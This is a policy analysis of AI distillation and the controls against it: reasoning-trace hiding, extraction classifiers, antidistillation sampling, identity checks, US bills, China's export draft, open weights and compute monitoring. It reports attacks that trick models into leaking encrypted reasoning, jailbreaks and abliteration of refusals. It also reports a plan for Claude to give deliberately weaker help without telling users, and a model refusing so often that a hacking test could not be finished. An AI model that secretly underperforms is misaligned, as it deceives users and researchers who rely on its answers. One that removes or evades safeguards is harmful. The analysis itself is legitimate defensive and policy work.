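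Moonshot's major releases are usually about six months apart. It expects that gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, which would delay Kimi K4 until around the middle of 2027. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which a person familiar with Moonshot said that safeguards had slowed its work. The person also said that Moonshot had begun to distil Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. Moonshot also plans to approach Chinese chipmakers and is looking for capacity in Europe, although the new limit applies to data centres there too.

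If these accounts are accurate, distillation helps developers but cannot replace chips. Moonshot reportedly expects to take twice as long without its rented chips, and Z.ai reportedly fell behind because of safeguards against distillation. The accounts are weaker evidence that chips and distillation are complements, because a developer would also slow down if it lost one of two partial substitutes. Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether losing chips makes distillation more or less useful to Moonshot. Its search for new teacher models and new chips at the same time is consistent with both.

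The sourcing is also weak. The claim that safeguards delayed GLM-5.5 rests on one anonymous person, who attributed the delay "partly" to them and gave no figures. Reuters does not say where its sources work or how they know, and Z.ai and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. People inside a company may prefer to blame American restrictions for a delay caused more by their own engineering. Several outlets have run the story, but they mostly repeat the same interviews, so their agreement adds little evidence.

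Even a well-informed insider would struggle to separate the causes of the delay. GLM-5.5 has about three trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, and developers have many more chances to fall behind schedule with a larger model. Z.ai has also partly opened its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips, and moving work to unfamiliar hardware could also cause delays. Reuters published the report with four days left in November, so the delay was perhaps a month against a schedule that Z.ai had never announced.

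The chip rule took effect only on 19 November and gave existing arrangements until February, so it is unlikely to explain why a model due that month was not ready, unless data centres had begun turning Chinese customers away in advance. The delay up to that point more likely reflects safeguards, engineering or older chip shortages. The sources only forecast the rule's effects, and the forecast for Moonshot assumes a complete loss of overseas compute, which the rule does not impose.

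Releases in 2027 should provide better evidence, because the two companies differ in how much they depend on rented American chips. Moonshot trains its models on them, while Z.ai can also use its own data centre. If the rule is what slows Chinese developers, Moonshot should fall further behind than Z.ai after February. If the safeguards are the main cause, both should slow by similar amounts, unless Moonshot finds Google's and Meta's models just as useful as the ones it has lost access to.

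## Controlling access to hosted models

Companies, not governments, created the safeguards that reportedly slowed Z.ai. A company that runs a model on its own computers can hide part of the model's output, block suspicious requests, alter answers, check who its customers are, or refuse to sell access. These controls make copying the model slower and more expensive, but they also affect customers who aren't trying to copy it.

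### Hiding reasoning traces

Anthropic has tested how much a follower loses when it gets summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full traces. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许), a report on a Chinese financial news site, a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. How much protection the summaries gave depends on the student's score before training. They still passed on about four-fifths of the gain if that score was 40%, but removed most of the gain if it was 70%. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI also found exact traces taught coding and defensive security better than summaries did, and that the advantage remained after some reinforcement learning.

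Providers cannot delete the reasoning traces, because a model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task. Anthropic therefore returns them to the customer's software in encrypted form, and the software sends them back with the next request. But the model can read the traces and may be tricked into repeating them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes operators who had been extracting traces this way since early July without breaking the encryption. According to Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

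Both companies have since restricted what customers can do with a conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the company rejects requests if the customer has changed the messages before a trace, unless the customer agrees to drop the trace. On several slightly older models, the rule covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse from new accounts. On some models, including the newest, Anthropic also stops accounts from using traces from unconnected accounts.

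OpenAI drops the reasoning in similar circumstances and scans the model's instructions to other software for leaks. In its own simulated attacks, the success rate for extracting reasoning from earlier prompts fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, a follower would need about two attempts per trace against the older model and 500 against the newer one. But a determined follower will look for attacks that OpenAI did not think to simulate.

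This also burdens honest developers, who may now have to rewrite the many programs that shorten the older parts of a long conversation, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through. Anthropic lets developers drop the affected traces as a stopgap, but warns that the model may then use many more tokens. O'Shei objects to hiding traces at all, arguing that customers pay for the tokens in them and that a trace is often the first sign that an AI agent has stopped following its instructions. The provider can still read the full trace, but the customer usually knows better what the agent was supposed to be doing.

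Hiding reasoning traces also doesn't stop a follower from using the model's answers, or from having the model clean data and grade a student model's attempts.

### Detecting extraction

Providers also look for signs of extraction in customer behavior, such as similar prompts from many accounts or traffic that moves to each new model within hours of its release. These signs aren't proof, because every common method of distillation also has innocent uses, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. For example, a company testing its own chatbot may ask a stronger model to grade thousands of answers, just as a follower trying to distill that model would.

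Anthropic screens requests with a two-stage classifier and says that its false-positive rate is below 0.1%. If that means the classifier wrongly blocks at most one legitimate request in a thousand, the ratio of correct to mistaken blocks depends on how common extraction is. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an extraction attempt and the classifier catches them all. In a million requests, it would block 100 attempts and up to 1,000 legitimate requests. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged customers for requests that such a classifier blocks, so honest customers will sometimes pay for requests blocked by mistake. The charge is meant to discourage distillers, who could otherwise retry for free. Anthropic also tightens the usage limits of accounts that keep trying, and has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began.

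Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. The figure measures "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), and can include only the extraction Anthropic recognises. Cleaning and grading do not require the model's hidden reasoning, so the figure provides little evidence about them.

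Even a 99% cut can leave a follower with a useful amount of data. Cutting the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba by 99% would have left 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples that DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. Many of those 1.5 million would probably be unusable. Defences that remove most of the data should hurt a developer copying a broad range of skills much more than one copying a few.

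Anthropic says that turning distillers away has cost it meaningful revenue, on traffic amounting to trillions of tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $10 million. The company also says the industry's incentives favour doing nothing, since defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers. CNAS disagrees, at least about the developers, arguing that they lose more by helping a competitor than they earn from its business. Both may be right over different periods, because a developer earns the revenue this quarter but faces the competitor some months later. Distillers can also move to other providers if only one tightens its defences.

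### Answers that teach less

Instead of hiding a trace, a provider could show one that is useful to read but harmful to learn from. *Antidistillation sampling* does this by changing how the teacher chooses each token. The provider replaces the teacher's logit for each possible next token, zᵢ, with

zᵢ′ = zᵢ + λ aᵢ

where aᵢ estimates how much a student would suffer from training on that token, and λ sets the strength of the effect. The provider calculates aᵢ with a small model that stands in for the unknown student. When several tokens are about equally plausible to the teacher, it now tends to pick the one that teaches worst. If λ is too large, the teacher's own answers deteriorate.

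*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), which introduced the method, reports that it made traces significantly less useful to students while the teacher performed as well as before. But according to *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026), running the stand-in model adds computation to every answer, and the altered traces can contain visible oddities, such as switching to another language in reply to an English question. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman (2026) adds that a follower can detect such traces statistically and then discard them or ask again.

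Hartman instead proposes removing sentences that strongly influence the model's answer but whose content appears elsewhere in the trace. This withholds the most important steps from the student model with little loss to a reader. In his experiments, it consistently hindered students with 1 to 3 billion parameters that learned from teachers with 7 and 12 billion.

Two other methods rewrite the trace after the teacher has finished it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewritten traces lowered the accuracy of students with 4 and 8 billion parameters. When the teacher was instead told to write unhelpful traces from the start, the students' accuracy stayed within 3% of their accuracy with ordinary traces, so the rewriting step seems essential. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*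 (2025) tries to keep everything a human reader would want. It observes that traces contain a lot of "self-talk", which carries little reasoning but is hard for a student to predict.

These results come from students far smaller than a flagship model, and a follower that does its own reinforcement learning may be able to repair the damage. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* makes this second objection in its title. The methods could still appeal to a provider that now hides its traces, because customers would get some of the reasoning back. But the displayed text would not be exactly what the model wrote, which makes it worse evidence of why an agent did something.

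Anthropic faced this problem of trust over a related safeguard in June 2026, when it announced that Claude Fable 5 would give deliberately less effective help with some work on frontier language models, without telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes its estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The next day Anthropic apologised for having made "the wrong trade-off" and said that flagged requests would go openly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as WinBuzzer (2026) reported. Silently weakening answers is attractive because a follower can't easily tell which ones to throw away. But a researcher measuring the model's abilities can't tell which answers were weakened either, and could publish a false result.

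### Checking customers' identities

Bans work badly when new accounts are easy to open. In the February campaigns against Claude, the average account made about 700 exchanges. These would have cost roughly $70 to $170, using Lambert's estimate of tokens per exchange and again assuming $10 per million tokens. If a convincing false identity cost $100, a strict identity check would roughly double the cost of such a campaign. That would add $2.4 million across all 24,000 accounts, which a large developer could easily afford.

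Identity checks are more useful for linking accounts, because a provider that knows 50 accounts share an owner can judge their traffic together. The checks burden people who can't easily prove who they are or would rather not, including students, independent researchers and customers in countries with poor record-keeping. Identity checks also can't stop real customers from selling their conversations afterwards. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls buying such conversations an elusive route, in contrast to direct extraction, which may be simple enough to stop.

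Controlling access is also difficult because many customers never deal with the developer. CNAS divides the evidence of a campaign into the prompts, the customer's identity, the network location of the requests and the customer's behaviour over time, and asks who can see each.

| Party | What it can see | What limits its help |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | All four kinds of evidence, on its own service | Sees little or nothing of use through cloud companies |
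| Cloud company that hosts the model | All four, on its own platform | Privacy promises to customers; less to lose from copying |
| Routing service | Who sent each request and which host received it | No duty to tell anyone; earns more from more traffic |
| Unauthorised reseller | Sometimes the customer and the prompts | Makes its money by hiding customers |
| Government | Intelligence about the organisations involved | Lacks detailed records of use |

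Amazon, for example, promises not to share customers' inputs or the model's outputs with the companies whose models it hosts. A bank or a hospital may choose Amazon for that reason. If a follower uses Claude through Amazon, Anthropic may therefore see none of the inputs or outputs, and the contracts can leave it unclear which company is responsible for monitoring them. The cloud companies also have less reason to monitor, since they sell access to many developers' models, including open-weight ones from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot.

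Routing services such as OpenRouter give application developers a single connection to many models. They have a legitimate purpose, but they can send the host their own credentials instead of the customer's, and they spread one customer's requests over several hosts. Suppose three hosts each investigate any group of accounts that exceeds a million exchanges. A distillation campaign of 2.4 million exchanges, split evenly among them, would trigger no investigation, though the routing service could see the total. OpenRouter has a setting that restricts requests to models whose developers permit distillation, but customers choose whether to turn it on.

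Resellers that serve customers in China sell unauthorised access, because American developers do not offer their models there. By June 2026 the largest seller of access to Claude had made more than 50,000 sales. One platform, which claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary expenses. Most of the traffic may well be harmless, since resellers also serve people who want help with coding or translation, but it makes a distillation campaign harder to detect. Whoever hosts the model can still read the prompts, because resellers have to pass them on to get answers.

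### Sharing warnings

If each party sees only a fragment of the evidence, the obvious remedy is to share it. CNAS proposes an industry forum in which developers, cloud companies and American routing services would share signs of extraction as they appear. The proposal is based on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members exchange hashes (short codes calculated from a file) so that each can recognise terrorist material without circulating the material itself. Members of the new forum would exchange hashes of suspicious prompts in the same way.

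The comparison is imperfect because people repost the same terrorist video many times, often unchanged, while a follower can have a model write a million different prompts. A hash that tolerates small changes would catch more of these prompts, but also more innocent ones that resemble them. Shared information about accounts, payments and networks would probably be more useful.

American companies already exchange some warnings under a 2015 cybersecurity law. Toner, citing private conversations, says their lawyers advise them to limit these exchanges because coordination between competitors may break antitrust law. She and CNAS want the Justice Department to state what is allowed. CNAS also sees legal uncertainty under the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may disclose about their customers. It wants guidance that permits companies to share technical indicators but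 not the content of conversations or the personal details of legitimate users. Another problem is that in June xAI did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, CNAS's preferred host for the exchange.

People who argue for sharing tend to overlook that antitrust law serves a purpose here. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and this applies to American start-ups as well as Moonshot. If a few leading companies share lists of suspected copyists and one of them wrongly flags a start-up, that start-up could lose access to every leading model at once. Guidance could reduce this risk by having companies share evidence instead of conclusions and by giving customers a way to appeal.

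### Restricting release

A developer can avoid most of these problems by keeping a model to itself, so that outsiders can't query it, or by selling access only to customers it has vetted. With a few hundred known customers, it can write stricter contracts, investigate unusual use by hand and sue if a customer resells the model's answers.

The delay this causes has a ceiling, because a follower can also reach the same capability without the model. Let s be the time a follower needs to learn from a model once it is on sale, m the time the leader holds the model back, and L the lag without any distillation. Counting from the day the leader has the capability,

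lag = the smaller of L and m + s

Suppose, as in the earlier example of chip controls, that the follower would lag by 8 months without distillation and needs 3 months to learn from a released model. If the leader releases its model at once, the follower catches up after 3 months. If the leader waits 4 months, the follower catches up after 7. Waiting longer than 5 months gains nothing more, because the follower would catch up after 8 months anyway. This calculation is crude, since followers can meanwhile learn from the leader's older models, which would shorten the 8-month lag and reduce how much the leader can gain by waiting.

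Under restricted release, the leading developer gives up sales during the months when its model is most valuable. Smaller businesses and academics get access last, and outside researchers can find fewer faults in a model they cannot use. Competitors also have a reason not to restrict their own models, because the first to sell an equivalent model to everyone takes the customers, and other developers can then train on that model's outputs. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a model with a dangerous skill. Defenders could use the delay to fix their systems, with help from the model itself if they are among the vetted customers. Restricted release protects against both direct misuse and copying, which few of the other controls do.

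### American government action

Companies can close accounts, but they can do little to a foreign competitor that opens new ones. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a March 2026 memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, bases its case for intervention on this problem. The companies accused in February presumably knew they were breaking the rules and went ahead because the expected penalty was trivial compared with the benefit, so detection alone would not deter them.

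The White House responded on 23 April with National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4), *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*, the memorandum in which Kratsios accused foreign entities of deliberate campaigns. In it, the government promises to share information with companies about who is extracting and how, develop best practices for defence, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The memorandum also recognises legitimate distillation, including for open-weight models. In a follow-up memo, also called *AI Distillation Attacks*, IAPS complained that NSTM-4 did not name the penalties or address Chinese companies' access to bought or rented chips. The November rule on remote access has since addressed rented chips, but the government still has no comprehensive policy on penalties for distillation.

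Representative Bill Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 after a session on 22 April. The bill would require the Commerce Department to assess each year for three years which organisations linked to countries of concern had carried out "model extraction attacks" or run networks of fraudulent accounts. A government committee would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their American assets. The bill would also create a public list of attackers and a voluntary channel for companies to report them. It has not become law, and in mid-November *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

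Critics of the bill, as summarised in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), object that it relies too heavily on companies' terms of service. These private contracts differ between companies and can change overnight, so a company could in effect alter what the government punishes. The critics would limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want explicit protection for open-source and safety research. Finally, they want a public summary of the evidence for each name on the list, because a company might otherwise be listed on the basis of its competitors' accusations. The bill already protects most American researchers, since it covers only organisations linked to countries of concern. The request for evidence is stronger, given how little OpenAI offered in public for its accusation against people linked to Moonshot.

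The proposed sanctions would work in different ways:

| Tool | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Require a licence, normally refused, to supply American technology | Does not clearly cover answers from a hosted model |
| Order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Bar American companies from serving named organisations; later, freeze assets | Severe, and could disrupt unrelated trade |
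| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 | Impose at least five of twelve sanctions for serious theft of trade secrets | Extracted answers may not count as trade secrets |

The Entity List has this gap because the Bureau of Industry and Security does not treat answers from an API as an export. CNAS would fill it first with the emergency order and later with the Remote Access Security Act. It recommends starting with the resellers and prohibiting services to the Chinese developers, and freezing the developers' assets only if they continue. But American companies already refuse to serve those developers, who get access by pretending to be someone else, so a legal ban would add little. A sanction would deter a company such as Alibaba only if it threatened something the company obtains openly, such as chips or dollar payments, and that would also hurt Alibaba's shops and cloud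 customers.

Kimi K3's release in July increased pressure on the US government to act. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that it compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. But by mid-October the government had not put any developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Zhou also cites David Sacks, who has advised Donald Trump on AI, as suggesting that companies' own defences could reduce the need for immediate intervention.

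Congress is also considering limits on the government's own use of Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act of 2026 (H.R. 10670), introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's proposed defence bill for 2027 would apply a similar ban to the Defense Department and extend it to models substantially derived from Chinese ones by distillation. Neither is law. They would reduce what a Chinese developer can earn from a copied model in the federal market, but would not make copying harder.

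The AI Cyber Defense Act, the bill for federal guidance that Johnson reported in October, is less strict. Its standards would be voluntary and would cover extraction by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Its definition of a distillation attack would have to exclude ordinary sharing between open models.

### China's draft export controls

China's government faces the same question about its own models. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use one through a website, an app or an API. The draft also exempts technology that developers have already made public.

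On this point, the Chinese draft is closer to existing American export law, which also doesn't restrict answers from a hosted model, than to what CNAS and IAPS want. Under the exemption, an American developer could learn from a restricted Chinese model without this counting as an export. China has less to lose from that for now, because its developers are mostly followers, many publish their weights, and they need foreign customers. If a Chinese company took a clear lead with a model that it kept on its own computers, China would lose much more from the exemption, and Beijing might well reconsider it.

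### The dispute over intervention

IAPS and CNAS argue that policymakers can't wait for exact measurements of the harm. IAPS acknowledges that a teacher's outputs do not always improve a student and may not help much with reinforcement learning, but thinks the potential for harm justifies precaution. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, puts the benefit to followers much higher. He told Johnson that they can stay 6 to 12 months behind for "5 to 10% of the spend". That implies a 10- to 20-fold saving, well above the several-fold saving in training compute that Epoch AI considers plausible for broad abilities.

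Toner accepts that Chinese companies are extracting capabilities through distillation and that this helps them, but she doubts it is the main reason they keep up. A company cannot steal a whole model through distillation, as a hacker could by copying the weights. She warns that measures aimed only at distillation divert effort from worse misuse and could restrict how American companies sell their products. She prefers measures that help against several threats at once, such as shared intelligence and better monitoring for all kinds of misuse. That is a good test for the controls described here. Identity checks, shared warnings and restricted release help against several threats, but altered traces target only distillation.

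Lambert objects to the debate's vocabulary, which he thinks confuses ordinary distillation, a technique researchers everywhere use, with the abuse of access by people who open false accounts. He notes in his Interconnects post that prominent early research on reasoning built on Google's Gemini. A law against "distillation" could deter such work but not a company that already lies about its identity. CNAS's definition partly meets this objection because it requires unauthorised access on a large scale for the benefit of a foreign adversary. But the controls a user can breach include "contractual" ones, so much still depends on what the provider's terms forbid.

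The Chinese defence that distillation is standard practice does not excuse the use of false accounts. But American developers are in an awkward position to object on grounds of ownership, because they face several lawsuits from writers, artists and news organisations who say the companies trained on their work without permission or payment. This makes it harder for Washington to persuade other governments that the offence is theft rather than a breach of contract, and it needs their help against resellers in Hong Kong and Singapore.

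Perhaps the most practical objection is that losing access to hosted models would barely affect large Chinese companies, as Millidge's argument about reinforcement learning suggests. The reported delay to GLM-5.5 is evidence against this, but it relies on one anonymous person's account.

If the objection is right about the largest companies, strict controls would mostly hold back smaller Chinese developers, as well as universities and start-ups in friendly countries, because they have fewer alternatives. A government worried about competition with Alibaba would then gain little to justify the harm to those universities and start-ups. A government worried about how many organisations can build a dangerous model might still think the controls justified, since they can most easily stop smaller groups. But even these groups could use an open-weight model as the teacher, which no provider can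 withdraw.

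## Published weights, inference compute and limits on training

AISI points out that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. A follower can then use the model as a teacher without an account. It can run the model on its own chips, read the complete reasoning traces, and get the full probabilities that on-policy distillation requires.

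Controls on hosted models can therefore protect only the capability that the best open-weight model lacks, which varies by subject. In a comparison of leading models published by the American company Thinking Machines in July 2026, the best open-weight model scored 99.2% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, and the best hosted model scored 99.9%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, they scored 82.7% and 89.5%. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of hard programming tasks, the scores were 62.1% and 80.0%. Cutting followers off from hosted models at that point would have deprived them of almost no capability in competition mathematics but a good deal in programming.

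The scores may even overstate what followers would lose, since the strongest models are often not the best teachers, as Lambert reports.

### Learning from a published model

Thinking Machines trained its model Inkling partly on synthetic data from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The company first pretrained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them per token, so by the 6ND formula pretraining took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the EU's threshold. Fine-tuning on the synthetic data came next and took a small fraction of the compute. Most went into reinforcement learning, in which Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at tasks.

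Inkling scored higher than its teacher, Kimi K2.5, on SWE-bench Pro (54.3% against 50.7%) and slightly lower on GPQA Diamond (87.2% against 87.9%). The teacher's performance evidently did not limit Inkling's, because Inkling went on to learn from its own attempts. Thinking Machines has not published a comparison with a version trained without the teacher's data, so it is unknown how much compute that data saved.

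Anthropic accuses Moonshot of copying Claude. If Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 learned from Claude, Thinking Machines' Inkling may have learned from Claude indirectly, although nobody has shown this. Thinking Machines used published models openly, so a rule against fraudulent accounts would not affect it. Other models could learn from Inkling in turn. Thinking Machines published Inkling's weights and planned to publish those of a smaller version, which it recommends for grading and for "generating synthetic data for other models".

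Researchers at the security company Graphistry have similarly suggested that Zhipu illegally distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Zhipu did not respond. If the researchers are right, GLM-5.2 still did not acquire all the abilities of both models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports scores of 21.4% for GLM-5.2, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. But whatever GLM-5.2 did learn from the two models is now available to every other follower.

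### Missing safeguards

An open-weight model is also a risk to people who never train anything with it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible military uses, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

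CAISI's results are more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get around its training. It refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step with no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI's results probably differ from SaferAI's because the testers framed their requests differently.

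These tests show only how easily a user can misuse the model by asking. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals, for instance through "abliteration", which finds the pattern of internal activity that produces refusals and deletes it from the weights. Better safety training by the developer would therefore help against casual misuse, but not much against a competent attacker. Hosted models are also vulnerable. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of general-purpose jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though xAI and Google can still fix these weaknesses because they host the models.

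Zhipu took more care with the next version, GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skill, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners tested the model during that time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. The two-week delay adds little to the months that defenders already have.

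Defenders also gain from open weights. AISI notes that organisations can run open-weight models without sending data to anyone, adapt them, and rely on them not to change. AISI uses such models for some of its own safety research. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. These benefits are large for most models and most uses, so the case against publishing weights is much stronger for a model with a particular dangerous skill than for models in general.

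### Chips for one copy and chips for a million

If governments cannot recall a model, they might still control the chips that run it, but running it takes few chips. Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but can run on a single cluster of only a few GPUs. The weights of the top open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

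Running the model for many people at once is another matter. Suppose an AI agent writes 50 tokens a second and its model uses 100 billion parameters per token. Generating the text takes

50 × 2 × 10¹¹ = 10¹³ FLOP a second

An H100 working at 10% of its peak speed provides about 10¹⁴, enough for ten agents.

| Use | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|
| Holding one copy of a top open-weight model | 13 |
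| Running 160 agents | 16 |
| Running 10,000 agents | 1,000 |
| Running a million agents | 100,000 |
| Training a frontier model | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The figures for agents are optimistic because they leave out the computation for reading documents and the memory each agent needs for its own work. They still roughly match an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, cited in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), that the chips used to train a model can afterwards run "millions" of copies.

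Limits on inference compute could therefore be much better at restricting how widely an organisation uses a model than at restricting who has one. A company needs a large data centre to run a million automated researchers, but a criminal doesn't need one to attack a single company. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

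### When extra inference replaces training

Inference compute can also make a model more capable. A reasoning model usually does better on a hard problem if it can write more before answering, or try several approaches and choose the best. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that this could break governance by training-compute thresholds. He gives a rule of thumb in powers of ten:

effective training compute = training compute + 0.7 × extra inference compute

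By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute gains the equivalent of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute. It performs like a model trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. That is above every threshold in force, although the model's actual training compute is below them all. The 0.7 is uncertain, as the studies Ord cites put it between 0.5 and 1, which would give anything from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

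Extra inference compute helps most on tasks where the model can check its answer, such as mathematics and programming, and on tasks that would take a person a long time. Many methods stop improving beyond a certain amount of compute. Ord acknowledges this as the main limit, but notes that developers keep raising that point. OpenAI showed that its o3 model could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

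Ord suggests a threshold with two tiers. The law would cover every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and any model above a lower figure, such as 10²⁴, that was trained to benefit from large amounts of inference. He admits that this is more complicated and less clear-cut. A bigger problem is that nearly all leading models are now reasoning models, so the lower figure would in practice become the threshold.

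Even so, the repair works surprisingly well for distilled models. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student learned from R1 to reason at length, and its total training compute of 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would put it in the second tier. The 14-billion-parameter student would also fall in that tier, but the 7-billion-parameter one, at 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would not. To cover these models, the law would have to count training on a teacher's reasoning traces as well as reinforcement learning.

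Ord points out that counting the compute of each use instead would regulate what people do with a model. A developer cannot know how people will use a model when it finishes training. But heavy inference also helps regulators by limiting how many agents a given set of chips can run. If each agent needs 100 times as much computation, 16 H100s can run one or two agents instead of 160. Ord therefore expects open-weight models to become less dangerous, since fewer people could afford to use them at full strength. This holds only while the extra computation is necessary, and distillation can remove the need for it.

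Google DeepMind used inference compute to train AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. A search program called the model thousands of times to find promising moves and look ahead. Model and search together played better than the model alone, but used much more computation. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the moves that the search would choose, so it could play them without searching. It repeated the cycle with the improved model, playing 25,000 games each time. Ord warns that a similar cycle with language models could lead to very rapid progress. The cycle would probably work best where programs can check the answers, and it may stall elsewhere. A law that counts only the training step would miss most of the computation. The EU's guidelines would include much more of it, because they also count the generation of non-public synthetic data.

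### What monitoring would have to distinguish

To govern inference, a regulator would have to determine whether a chip is training a model or running one, which model it is running, and for what purpose, with each question harder to answer than the last.

Researchers have made progress on detecting prohibited training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used an external coil to record 23.4 hours of the electric current flowing into a GPU. He fitted a statistical model to the current during permitted work (inference and idling) and used it to flag anything that looked different. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. When an operator alternated training with inference, the model caught all 188 attempts, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8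 hours.

One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate. If that rate held for each GPU separately, a data centre with 20,000 GPUs would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need to combine signals from many chips. The method also depends on honest and complete recordings of the permitted work, but it needs neither the operator's data nor access to the chip.

But the monitor would miss the part of distillation in which a teacher model generates answers for a student model to learn from. That is inference, which the monitor is meant to allow. It would flag only the student's training, and only if that ran on monitored chips.

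The second question requires more cooperation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that issue a tamper-resistant receipt for each workload, which could confirm that an approved model was running without revealing what users asked. An operator could also add up its receipts to show that they account for the full capacity of its data centre, with none left for a secret training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates the readiness of twenty methods for governing inference. According to the paper, counting a model's reasoning tokens and tracking which data centre served a request are ready for use. It rates proof that a model ran inside a secure part of a chip as near-term, and using the energy or cost of each request as a signal as speculative.

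To learn what a model is being used for, a person or program has to examine the requests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes running small classifiers beside the model, so that inspectors see only the results and can rerun a sample to check them. This is much less intrusive than sending every conversation to a government. But hospitals and law firms that run open-weight models themselves for privacy would still lose that privacy, and the classifiers could block legitimate medical or security work. Telling distillation from ordinary use would also be as hard for the classifiers as it is for today's providers.

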